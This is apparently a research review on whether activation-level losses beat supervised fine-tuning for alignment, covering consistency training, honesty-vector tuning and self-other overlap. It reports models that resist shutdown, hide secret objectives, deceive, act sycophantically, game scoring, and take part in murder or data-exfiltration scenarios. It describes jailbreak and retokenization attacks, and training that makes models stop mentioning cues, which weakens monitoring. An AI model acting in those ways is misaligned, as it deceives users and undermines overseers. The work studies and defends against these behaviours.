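Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from actions. However, rewriting a response can improve it in several ways, and they did not compare reasons with other additions of the same length. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran smaller experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of reasons. In the simplest, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 arithmetic and algebra problems whose solutions ended with the answer in a box, a formatting command common in mathematics. They wanted the model to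 box its answers to everything, including questions about gifts or food. After training on the solutions alone, it did so for 10.3% of non-mathematical questions. When every training response began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it did so for 94.5%.

After training with the boxed answers themselves excluded from the loss, the model still boxed 97.4% of its answers. This is probably because it learned to write the sentence saying that it always boxes its answers, and writing that sentence made it more likely to box the next answer. Putting the sentence at the start of the model's response at test time also increased boxing.

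De la Fuente and Conmy also tried a placebo, replacing the reason with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which does not mention boxes. The model then boxed 62.5% of its non-mathematical answers. With other neutral sentences, it boxed between 21.5% and 44.5%. They can't fully explain this, but suggest that the most effective of these sentences may have made any question look like an exercise with a formatted answer. Without the placebo, they would have credited the whole rise from 10.3% to 94.5% to the content of the reason.

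Two further experiments used the richer behaviours of giving weight to animal suffering and arguing against being shut down. In the animal welfare experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote advice on topics such as pest control and food, then rewrote it to make the moral reasons more explicit. It also produced a stripped version that kept the recommendations but justified them by cost, cleanliness or convenience. For example, one response recommends carrying a harmless spider outdoors because it may be able to suffer, while the stripped version recommends doing so because it makes less mess. On 200 new prompts, models trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals than those trained on the stripped version.

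This controls for the recommended action and roughly for length, which the honeypot experiments did not. But the judge scored each response for how much concern it expressed, and the stripped data lacked exactly those expressions. The result shows that models carry a style of justification over to new questions. It's weaker evidence that they would act differently when no one asks for an explanation. The honeypot tests are better evidence on that point because they measure what the model does.

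### Which tokens count, and whose mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found a case where the same text had very different effects depending on which parts the model trained on. They wrote two short conversations for each of 385 school-level questions, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples with ordinary SFT.

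They tested it on tasks of 20 to 150 turns in which the system prompt told the model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. In a travel-booking task, for example, the model had to choose only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. The researchers then asked the model whether it had a secret objective and scored its answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of confessions that were true) and recall (the share of secret objectives the model confessed to). The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original revealed none.

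In the full method, the loss covers both of the model's turns, so the model learns to give false answers as well as to admit them. When the loss covered only the admissions, with the false answers left as context, confessions fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model no longer revealed any details on any task. Adding a system prompt that told the model to answer falsely, which made the false answers more like ones it would produce itself, restored part of the effect.

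Another pair of datasets used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the generalisation disappeared when the training labels were factually correct, so that the model called its usual answer false, but much of it returned when the labels matched the model's apparent beliefs. A plausible explanation is that the factual labels taught the model to say things it does not believe, while the other labels taught it to report its beliefs.

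Li and colleagues also tested smaller changes to the data. Reversing 10% of the admissions weakened the effect, but mixing in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data did not. Training the model under a system prompt that told it to admit factual mistakes stopped it from disclosing details on two tasks, which is consistent with work on inoculation prompting. A prompt describing a generally honest character increased disclosure on two tasks.

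Another possible reason for the confessions is that the fine-tuned model pays less attention to system prompts, which is where it was told to keep the objective secret. In a separate test where the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the original GPT-4.1 obeyed the system prompt 72% of the time and the fine-tuned model 61%. Training on false answers caused this drop, and the version trained only on admissions avoided it. A difference in confessions between those two versions could therefore reflect either honesty or obedience to the system prompt. The datasets of hard questions are better evidence for honesty, because they contain the same false answers and differ in what the model says about them. A test where confessing broke no instruction would be more convincing.

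### Order, starting point and model family

The order of the examples can matter as much as their content. De la Fuente and Conmy tried to make Qwen3-32B less inclined to protect itself at others' expense by training it on 9,963 responses, written by Claude Opus, that expressed a philosophy of impermanence. In fictional scenarios about murder and about secretly copying data out, the average rate of misbehaviour fell from over 40% to about 2%. But accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, also fell, from 70% to 48%.

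The researchers then mixed 2,956 ordinary instructions, with Qwen's own answers, into the philosophical examples. Accuracy was 69% and misbehaviour 4%. In an earlier series of runs, they had trained on such instructions after the philosophical examples instead. Accuracy recovered to 71%, but misbehaviour returned to 41%, about where it had started. The runs also differed in other ways, so the size of the gap is approximate. The first recipe shows that SFT can achieve both safety and ability, but a researcher who used the second as a baseline could conclude that one must be traded for the other.

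The starting model is also part of the baseline. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before alignment fine-tuning. Depending on the documents, the same fine-tuning could lead two models to adopt different values. Such documents may also make behaviour more durable. When de la Fuente and Conmy continued training on harmless instructions, a model lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour if it had not been trained on such documents first, and up to 39% if it had, though they ran each condition only once.

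Internal effects vary across model families too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* studies six methods that train on preference data, which mark some responses as better than others. None is plain SFT, although one, ORPO, adds a preference term to the SFT loss. The paper uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. DPO, another of the six methods, lowered the probe's best accuracy from 84.4% to 80.3% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 89.0% to 84.7% in Qwen3-4B, but left it at about 77% in SmolLM3-3B. All three models' scores on a general conversation benchmark changed little.

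ORPO's results also differed by model family, but they are harder to interpret. ORPO suppressed a prominent internal feature in Llama and Qwen but left the corresponding feature in SmolLM at its normal level. It also badly damaged Llama and Qwen, whose benchmark scores fell from 6.33 to 2.12 and from 7.35 to 5.41, while SmolLM's score hardly changed. ORPO ran at ten times DPO's learning rate, so the damage to the models, rather than ORPO's loss, may explain the suppressed feature. Different methods also used different versions of the preference data. If a new method and SFT change one model's internals differently, the difference may therefore come from the learning rate, the data or the model's family.

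### What a fair SFT baseline needs

Nobody can try every dataset, so no experiment can show that a method beats the best possible SFT. It can show that the method beats SFT when both have had the same information and similar effort. That requires several things:

- The people or models who write the SFT responses need whatever information the new method uses. If the method uses a written principle, or a prompt that describes the desired trait, the writers should have the same text and be free to revise their responses in light of it.
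- The comparison needs more than one SFT dataset. Answers alone, answers with reasons, and answers with irrelevant text of the same length would be a reasonable minimum, and researchers should report how many others they tried.
- The training prompts should vary in wording, format and system prompt. If the new method's data include several formats, or lists of tools that the model never has to use, the SFT data should include them too.
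- Where the desired behaviour is to report something about itself, such as a mistake or a belief, the responses should agree with what the model would actually say or believe. The researchers should also state which tokens the loss covers.
- Besides separately tuned settings, both methods need the same starting checkpoint and the same share of ordinary data at the same point in training. A second model family is worth the cost if the claim is about internals.
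- Some of the tests should look nothing like either method's training data, and others should measure what training may have damaged, such as scientific knowledge or obedience to system prompts.

The scoring needs equal care. De la Fuente and Conmy found that one AI grader reported about twice as many murders as a more careful procedure did, and that its errors were larger for some training methods than for others. In another comparison, two models appeared to differ by 8.3 percentage points when they were tested on separate occasions, but by only 0.2 points when they were tested together.

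## Consistency training: matching outputs or matching activations

Consistency training allows a nearly clean comparison between SFT and a representation loss. Its output version (BCT) and its activation version (ACT) use the same pairs of prompts and aim for the same behaviour, so they differ mainly in where they measure the error. Researchers use both against sycophancy and jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. In each case, the model usually responds well to a plain request but badly when something irrelevant is added to the prompt.

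### Two losses for one pair of prompts

Suppose a model answers B to "Which city is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra". Irpan and colleagues call this question the clean prompt. The wrapped prompt puts an opinion, such as "I think it's A, but what do you think?", before the same question, and the model now answers A.

For BCT, the developer samples the model's answer to the clean prompt, then fine-tunes the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt:

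L(BCT) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where y is the answer to the clean prompt. This is ordinary SFT with a particular choice of data.

ACT uses no responses. The developer runs the model on both prompts and compares the residual stream at the tokens that both prompts end with, which here are the tokens of the question:

L(ACT) = average over t and l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(wrapped prompt, θ) − hₜ,ₗ(clean prompt, θ₀)‖²

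The index t runs over the shared final tokens and l over the layers. The current weights are θ, and the weights before training are θ₀. If one of these vectors had only two entries, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (5, −3) on the wrapped one, it would contribute 3² + 4² = 25. The clean activations stay fixed, so training can lower the loss only by moving the wrapped activations towards them.

ACT matches activations only over the shared ending because, in early experiments, matching them at every position made the model behave erratically. But the opinion is still in the prompt, and the model can attend to it directly while writing its response. BCT can correct for this because it trains the response itself. This limitation of ACT may matter more for jailbreaks, where the added text often includes instructions on how to write.

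Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. Overwriting every layer raised the rate at which the model resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to 86%. Overwriting only layer 20 raised it to 65%.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a separate search over learning rates for each method. They measured sycophancy on exam questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model resisted:

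| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Neither method changed accuracy on the plain questions by more than 2.5 points. The choice of training text mattered much more than the choice of loss. Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, lowered Gemini's accuracy from 90% to 66%, and Gemini resisted suggestions only 81% of the time.

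For jailbreaks, they kept only examples where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 per model. They then tested how many attacks succeeded and how many harmless requests that look harmful the model still answered. For Gemini, averaged over two test sets each, the results were:

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
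|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| SFT on Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT blocked far more attacks, and ACT caused fewer needless refusals. These runs differ in strength, so the table doesn't show which method has the better trade-off. BCT reduced attack success by about 2.8 points for every point it lost in harmless requests answered, and ACT by about 3.5, but there were only 191 harmless requests, too few to tell those ratios apart. Some BCT runs with other learning rates blocked fewer attacks and caused fewer needless refusals. A BCT run that answered 88% of harmless requests, as ACT did, would have been more informative.

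The last row is directly relevant to whether ACT can do something SFT can't. After SFT on an older model's responses, the model answered nearly as many harmless requests as after ACT and let through a third as many attacks. But after SFT on Gemma 2's responses, Gemma 3 27B answered 70% of the harmless requests in one test set, compared with 89% after BCT and 100% after ACT.

Training with the BCT and ACT losses together gave almost the same result as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues had multiplied the ACT loss by 10⁻⁴ and suspect that BCT's gradient dominated ACT's, so this result is weak evidence that ACT adds nothing.

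Gemini's style of response also differed between the two methods. After ACT, it explained its refusals more, and it more often played along with a role-play while withholding the dangerous information. After BCT, it tended to refuse outright. BCT trains the model towards particular wordings, which may explain the difference.

### More internal targets and more threats

In June 2026, Gautam and colleagues added two more internal targets. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the hidden units of the feed-forward layers (MLPs) on the two prompts. Its loss is 1 minus their cosine similarity, averaged over shared tokens and layers. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how each attention head distributes its attention over earlier tokens. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their mean. This divergence stays finite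 even when a head gives a token zero attention on one prompt but not on the other.

Both methods train LoRA adapters on the attention weights and leave the feed-forward weights frozen. MLPCT can therefore change the activations of feed-forward units only by changing the units' inputs through attention.

On exam questions with a wrong suggestion, averaged over five models, the suggestion kept 95% of its original influence after BCT, 10% after MLPCT, 9% after AttCT and 3% after ACT. The large advantage of internal targets didn't carry over to a different kind of sycophancy. On a set of questions where the original models sided with the user's stated views 90% of the time, the trained models still did so 78% to 84% of the time with every method.

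The other four threats show the limits of matching activations. In one, an attacker supplies the opening words of the model's response. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so activations at the prompt tokens are identical with and without the attack, and an activation loss on them has nothing to correct. BCT compares outputs after the attacker's words. It reduced the extra compliance they caused from 52% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to 0% in Gemma 3 27B. However, the training data in this case also included some ordinary refusals, which may have helped.

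Another threat is what they call frustration. A user rejects the model's answer twenty times without giving a reason, and Gemma 3 27B's responses start to read as distressed. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model rated as highly distressed after twenty rejections:

| Training | Chat requests | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 89% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78% | 47% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% |
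| ACT | 90% | 87% |
| AttCT | 85% | 91% |
| MLPCT | 89% | 95% |

On the puzzles, the model trained with ACT had a slightly lower final rate than the original model, but its average distress over the whole conversation was higher. The other two internal methods also raised average distress. On the chat requests, ordinary instruction training also worsened results, so fine-tuning of any kind may cause part of the damage there.

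Gautam and colleagues convincingly attribute the failure to a mismatch between the prompts. The clean prompt contains only the original question, while the wrapped prompt contains a long series of rejected answers. Most of the text they matched therefore had no counterpart in the clean prompt, which left the loss without a sensible target. BCT needed only a calm response to train on. It also had more information, because another model had rewritten some of those responses to suit the tone. The result shows that SFT is easier to use when someone can write an example of the desired behaviour and no clean prompt isolates it. It is weaker evidence that no activation loss could work.

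In a third case, a prompt lists innocuous biographical facts that together suggest a particular person, and the model takes on that identity. BCT stopped this for all 44 people tested, whether it was trained on facts about one dictator or about Gandhi. MLPCT also stopped it, but lowered the judge's alignment score from 90 to 60 for responses to prompts with facts about benign figures. ACT reduced adoption of the harmful identities from 93% to 39%. The last threat is bad behaviour that returns with the prompt used in inoculation prompting. Gautam and colleagues tested only BCT against this threat, and it almost eliminated the behaviour.

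BCT also changed behaviors it wasn't training more than the activation methods did, for better and worse. After BCT on frustration, Gemma gave better-aligned responses when facts about a harmful person came before the question (63 out of 100, up from 53) and much worse ones when the facts came after it (48, down from 78). The activation methods hardly changed the average score in either case. Gautam and colleagues also describe the same BCT model as far easier to jailbreak, with attack success rising from 49% to 87%. But their appendix gives 49% and 87% as refusal rates, which would mean the opposite, so it is unclear whether BCT made the model easier or harder to jailbreak.

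### Why the jailbreak results disagree

The two groups tested BCT on two of the same models and got very different results. Irpan and colleagues reduced attack success on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, from 76% to 11% in Gemma 3 27B and from 89% to 34% in Gemma 3 4B. In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, attack success rose from 49% to 51% in the 27B model and from 51% to 61% in the 4B model. AttCT did best of the methods Gautam and colleagues tested, lowering average attack success over five models from 35% to 27%, although it raised attack success in Qwen3 4B from 6% to 27%.

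The paper's results don't establish how ACT compares with BCT on jailbreaks. One table lists exactly the same average attack rates for both methods, but according to the caption of another, ACT was not tested on jailbreaks.

Several differences in training could explain the gap for BCT. Gautam and colleagues had between 65 and 175 usable prompts per model, each with up to four disguises, and trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for 500 steps. Irpan and colleagues had several times as many examples, trained the attention weights directly and tuned the learning rate. The two groups also trained on different jailbreaks.

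Insufficient training seems the most likely explanation. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that BCT needed at least 2,000 examples before it reliably reduced the influence of a misleading cue. But Gautam and colleagues' BCT also did little against sycophancy, where they had 4,000 prompts, so the learning rate may also matter. They used a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and three passes through the data for the biographical facts, where BCT worked perfectly, but tuned their two new losses on sycophancy at 3 × 10⁻⁶, almost seventy times lower. At that rate, BCT might have learned very little.

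One result doesn't fit this explanation. BCT failed to protect Gemma 3 27B from jailbreaks, but the model had clearly learned something from the jailbreak data, because it followed users' wrong suggestions less than half as much and its average distress score fell from 4.5 to 0.8. Even so, Irpan and colleagues' result is the better guide to what BCT can do, because they tuned each method separately and used more data.

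### Training on fewer prompts

*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, November 2026) tests both kinds of matching on pairs of prompts that contain the same text but split it into different tokens. A model normally receives "river" as one token, but "riv" followed by "er" spells the same word. Models can usually read text split in unusual ways, but some splits make them less likely to refuse a harmful request. The paper trains models to respond to unusual splits as the original model does to the normal one.

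The attack originally succeeded on 40% of harmful requests against OLMo 2 7B. Matching the original model's full output probabilities with a KL loss reduced this to 2%. Matching a response sampled from the original model, which is essentially BCT, reduced it to 3%, and matching activations at the end of the prompt reduced it to 4%. The three methods showed no detectable difference in attack success.

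They also ran ordinary SFT on the split prompts, using an existing dataset's answers to harmless requests and the original model's refusals of harmful ones. Attack success again fell to 2%, but the model refused 24% of safe requests, compared with 7% before training and 9% after training on its own sampled responses. The SFT model's refusal rate varied with the random seed. Still, this run and the one on sampled responses used the same form of loss and differed mainly in who wrote the harmless answers, so the text is the most likely cause of the extra refusals.

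A difference between output and activation matching appeared when Wolf and colleagues reduced the number of training prompts. They used Llama 3.2 3B and cut the harmful prompts from 320 to 40, with the harmless ones in proportion. In one version they generated extra splits of the remaining prompts to keep the number of distinct training examples the same:

| Loss and training prompts | Attacks that succeed | Change in maths accuracy |
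|---|---|---|
| Output KL, all prompts | 2% | −8 points |
| Output KL, one eighth | 6% | −16 points |
| Output KL, one eighth, extra splits | 21% | −26 points |
| Activations, all prompts | 1% | −2 points |
| Activations, one eighth | 2% | −4 points |
| Activations, one eighth, extra splits | 1% | −6 points |

This is the best evidence in these studies that an activation loss can generalise better than an output loss. But it comes from one model with one training run per condition, and some of the variation looks like noise. For example, the KL runs lost more maths accuracy with a quarter of the prompts than with an eighth. This activation loss also covered every layer along a sampled response, so it gave the model much more to match than ACT does.

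Wolf and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they haven't tested. Let δ be the difference between the student's and the original model's final hidden state at some position. For small δ, the KL loss is about

½ δᵀGδ, with G = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where W is the matrix that turns the hidden state into logits and p holds the original model's output probabilities. The activation loss is simply ‖δ‖², up to scaling. The matrix G gives weight only to directions that affect the next token.

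For example, suppose a model has two hidden numbers, a and b, and two possible tokens, each with probability 0.5. The first token's logit is a, the second's is 0, and b affects neither. An error of 0.2 in a adds about 0.005 to the KL loss and 0.04 to the activation loss. An error of 5 in b adds nothing to the KL loss and 25 to the activation loss. Output matching therefore concentrates its corrections on the directions that the model also uses for everything else it writes. Training hard on a few prompts with output matching could disturb those directions and damage other abilities. Activation matching spreads its corrections more evenly.

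On other attacks, the better loss varied by model. For one attack that appends text to a request, matching activations at the end of the prompt lowered the success rate on all three models tested, while the KL loss raised it on two. But that version of activation matching caused the largest drop in benchmark accuracy on the two smaller models.

### Is ACT just BCT in disguise?

Since the two methods did equally well on sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues tested whether they were making the same correction by training Gemma 3 4B with each method and measuring the other method's loss. The results suggested that the corrections differ, because BCT pushed the activations further apart and ACT barely lowered the output loss. Gautam and colleagues repeated the test with four losses and found that training on one of the three internal losses tended to lower the other two, while BCT mainly lowered its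 own loss.

These results are easy to overinterpret because activation distance weights every direction equally, including those with no effect on the response. A model could learn to ignore the user's opinion when answering but still represent it, in which case the distance would remain large or even grow.

The output loss has a similar weakness because it averages over all the tokens in a response. If ACT raises the probability of the correct answer letter from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss at that token falls by 0.59. In a 100-token response, the average loss falls by only 0.006, even though the model now usually gives the right answer.

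The result may also be specific to that setting. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, training on outputs with a KL loss did bring activations together, almost eliminating the final-layer distance between normal and unusual splits of harmful prompts. Their loss used full output probabilities, which carry more information than sampled tokens. Two splits of the same text also have the same meaning, whereas a sycophancy prompt contains an opinion that its clean version lacks.

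Closer activations didn't guarantee better behaviour, either. When Wolf and colleagues trained with the KL loss on harmless prompts alone, the activation distance on harmful prompts still fell by about three quarters, but attack success fell only from 40% to 32%.

Gautam and colleagues' comparison of activation shifts doesn't settle the matter. In deeper feed-forward layers, BCT's shift pointed partly against those of the internal methods, but BCT had failed to make that model less sycophantic. Their patching experiment has the same problem. Activations from the BCT model barely helped the original model, as expected when BCT training had improved the model so little.

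In another test, they added each method's shift to the original model and then subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer. This cancelled the effect for all four methods. They conclude that BCT works through the same pathway as the others, but in a different direction. However, later layers read only from the residual stream, so almost any effect would disappear under this test.

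Wolf and colleagues compared models in which both kinds of training had worked. They trained a probe on the original model's activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts. With the models under attack, the probe detected only 32% of harmful prompts in the original model, but 92% after output matching with the KL loss and 98% after activation matching, so both losses had preserved the signal the probe used. This is one signal in one model, but it suggests that output and activation matching can reach similar internal solutions when both succeed.

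A more direct test would be an output-matched control, in which a model is trained with SFT on the ACT model's responses to wrapped prompts, but neither Irpan and colleagues nor Gautam and colleagues report one. BCT is similar, but its targets are the original model's answers to clean prompts, so it can't show whether SFT on the ACT model's own responses would produce the same behaviour.

### When the model's own behaviour is the problem

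BCT and ACT both treat the model's behaviour on the clean prompt as correct. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it isn't. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied consistency training. The table shows the average change in how often the fault appeared, over 20 runs per cell:

| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
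| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Relying on a misleading correlation | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Both methods made sycophancy worse on average. Africa and Mani explain that their models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, whereas Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered those prompts well. Consistency training spread whatever the model already did, and matching activations instead of outputs didn't remove the risk of spreading bad answers.

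The misleading correlation is the only fault for which the average effects of BCT and ACT have opposite signs. BCT reduced it in 14 of 20 runs and ACT in 6. This suggests a difference between the methods, but many of the runs started from the same base model, so they aren't 20 independent tests.

Even when the clean answer is correct, BCT can train the model not to mention a user's suggestion, whether or not the suggestion still influences its answer, because the clean prompt contains no suggestion for the answer to mention. Imran and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, looking only at questions where a misleading cue had changed the model's answer. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often in those cases. Control runs on pairs of identical clean prompts indicated that the consistency objective was responsible. A form of on-policy consistency training whose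 reward depends only on how often the model follows the cue mostly avoided the problem.

This could make a model harder to monitor, because people often look for bad influences in its written reasoning. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because BCT changes which questions still fool the model. If it mainly fixes those where the model used to mention the cue, the model will leave the cue unmentioned in a larger share of the remaining cases, even if it hasn't learned to hide anything.

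Better generalisation didn't always make up for this drawback. Imran and colleagues trained on one type of cue and tested on five others. BCT reduced the average influence of the new cues in Llama but not in GPT-OSS, mainly because GPT-OSS became more susceptible to the only multi-turn cue.

Imran and colleagues argue that ACT should also discourage a model from mentioning the cue, but they tested only BCT. ACT does not directly train the wording of a response, so its effect could be smaller. But if ACT removes the internal trace of the cue without fully removing its influence, the model may mention the cue less even when it still affects the response.

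## Losses on hidden states for honesty and for preserving alignment

ACT pulls a model's activations towards the ones it has on a cleaner version of the same prompt. Where no clean prompt exists, researchers have also used losses on hidden states to pull activations towards a direction associated with honesty, to make a model process prompts about itself and about other people similarly, and to keep activations from shifting on well-behaved text while the model learns something new. The SFT controls in these experiments are weaker than the one for ACT, and the work on prompts about self and others has no SFT control.

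### Training towards an honesty vector

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, tried to make Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, more honest. Ackerman first found a direction for honesty in the residual stream by giving the model simple factual claims and asking whether they were true. Each claim appeared twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be always honest and the right answer filled in, and once with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest and the wrong answer filled in. The honesty vector v is the average difference between the activations in the two cases, scaled to length 1.

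Fine-tuning used the same claims without the instructions. The loss was

L = 0.5 · (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2 + λ · L(SFT)

where h is the residual stream in layers 11 to 17 at one position just before the answer, and λ is a small weight. L(SFT) raises the probability of the right answer, which is a single letter, A or B. The first term is 0 when h points the same way as v, 0.25 when they are at right angles and 0.5 when they are opposite. If v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the term is 0.1. Doubling h to (6, 8) changes nothing, because only the direction counts.

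Unlike ACT's target, which changes with each prompt, v is the same for every claim. Fully minimizing the first term would leave only v at that position and erase whatever else the model had computed there. Ackerman found that pushing too hard toward v produces gibberish, and included the token loss to prevent this.

For comparison, Ackerman trained another copy of the model with the token loss alone. Both copies did well on new claims of the same kind. The more interesting test used open-ended prompts, where the model could write up to 150 tokens. Twenty were morally ambiguous questions, and 21 gave the model a reason to lie, for example by casting it as a travel agent who earns a large commission on a resort with many complaints. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether the trained or the original model's response was more honest. They saw each pair in both orders, and a judgement that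 changed with the order counted as a tie. Averaged over the two judges, the results were:

| Training and prompts | Trained model more honest | Original more honest | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token loss, ambiguous questions | 30.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Token loss, reasons to lie | 35.7% | 19.0% | 45.2% |
| Both losses, ambiguous questions | 62.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Both losses, reasons to lie | 73.8% | 14.3% | 11.9% |

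According to both judges, the model trained with losses on both tokens and hidden states was significantly more honest than the original, and the model trained on tokens alone was not. When Ackerman trained models to be dishonest, training with both losses made the model significantly more dishonest than the original, and training on tokens alone again did not. The difference between the two kinds of training was also significant when the judges compared them directly.

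The results favor the added term, but the two runs also differed in other ways. Training with the vector changed two matrices in each attention block and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Ackerman had chosen those matrices by searching for the most effective ones. Training on tokens changed all the matrices in the same layers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The token run may therefore have been weaker. Judges couldn't separate the token-trained models from the original in 35% to 48% of cases, compared with 0% to 25% for the others, which is consistent with this explanation. Setting the vector term to zero and changing nothing else would have isolated its effect.

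The vector also carried information from an instruction that the SFT data lacked. It was found using prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, and Ackerman applied it at the line break before the word "Answer". At that point in those prompts, the model had read the instruction but not the answer letter, so a vector from that position can reflect only the instruction. The added term therefore trains the model to have activations more like those it has when told to be honest. A fairer baseline would be to sample written responses under the honest instruction, remove the instruction and fine-tune on the responses.

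Even without that, single letters in a fixed format are about the least promising SFT data for changing how a model writes. De la Fuente and Conmy's arithmetic experiment shows how much one added sentence can matter.

The updates differed, and the activations moved towards v. The open-ended results suggest that out-of-distribution behaviour also differed from that of this SFT run, but I would not extend that to SFT in general. Ackerman did not test durability.

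### Self-other overlap

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes a loss with no fixed target, whereas the honesty vector gives the model one. The idea comes from neuroscience, where some studies find that unusually altruistic people have more similar brain responses to their own distress and other people's, and that people with psychopathic traits have less similar ones.

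Each training example is a pair of unfinished prompts. In one, the model is planning to steal some item and has to point out a room to itself. In the other, Bob is planning to steal it and the model has to point out a room to Bob. The prompts don't say what rooms there are, and no response follows. The loss is

L = average of (a(you) − a(Bob))²

where a is the output of the attention block at one chosen layer and the average runs over its entries. Suppose each vector had a single entry, 1 for "you" and 5 for "Bob". The gradients would be −8 and 8, so the loss would pull the two values towards each other equally. ACT, by contrast, fixes the clean side and moves only the other.

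The test for deception is a scenario in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item and another contains a valuable one, which the model and Bob both want to steal. Bob asks where the valuable item is. If the model sends him to the wrong room, the answer counts as deceptive.

In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Carauleanu and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B's rate of deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, averaged over five training runs. To save computation, they minimised the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities on the two prompts instead of using a loss on hidden states. The result is therefore evidence about a loss on outputs, though an unusual one because it has no target response.

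The later version does use the loss on attention outputs. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training:

| Test | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 2.7 |
| Treasure hunt | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Escape room | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob made almost no difference in the burglar test. Training slightly lowered the two larger models' scores on a general conversation benchmark, from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5. Although all the training prompts were about stealing, the effect of training carried over to the treasure hunt and the escape room, much better in the larger models than in Mistral.

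The internal measurements are less consistent. In Mistral, the average squared distance between activations on the two kinds of prompt fell from 0.107 to 0.048 with the loss on outputs, but only to 0.078 with the loss on hidden states. On these numbers, matching outputs produced more internal overlap than matching one layer's activations, though other settings also changed between the two versions. In Gemma, the average distance in the feed-forward layers did not change, even though deceptive answers fell by 91 points. The researchers then measured the attention layers, where the distance fell from 11 to 7.7.

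### Is self-other overlap a roundabout form of SFT?

Critics of the method think that training on honest answers would achieve the same thing more simply. A model would recommend the room with the valuable item to itself, but it sends Bob to the other one. If it has to process both questions alike, it must give the same answer to both, probably the more obvious one. By the same logic, a model trained to process a question about the colour of a clear sky in the same way as one about the colour of an odd stop sign might answer "blue" to both.

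The critics also doubt that the method extends to realistic deception. The two prompts to pair are obvious for Bob the burglar, but it is much harder to choose a pair that would stop a model from flattering users or from behaving well only during training. Too much overlap might also lead a model to confuse itself with the user, so that it makes itself a sandwich when the user asks for one.

The developers reply that the training prompts mention no rooms, so the model has no obvious answer to copy from one prompt to the other. They also find it surprising that honest answers became more common in all three models, since a loss that favours neither side could have left the model choosing rooms at random or made it deceptive towards itself as well. They want overlap only in narrow areas, such as dangerous kinds of deception. They have not claimed that the method beats SFT and accept that they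 should probably run that comparison, but they regard the experiments as a test of whether the method works at all.

Squared error pulls the two sides toward each other equally, but KL divergence does not. For example, if there are only two tokens and the first distribution gives one of them a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.5, gradient descent on KL(first‖second) pushes that token's logit up by 0.40 in the second distribution and down by only 0.20 in the first. Equal pulls on two activations may still move them by different amounts, because the same weights compute both.

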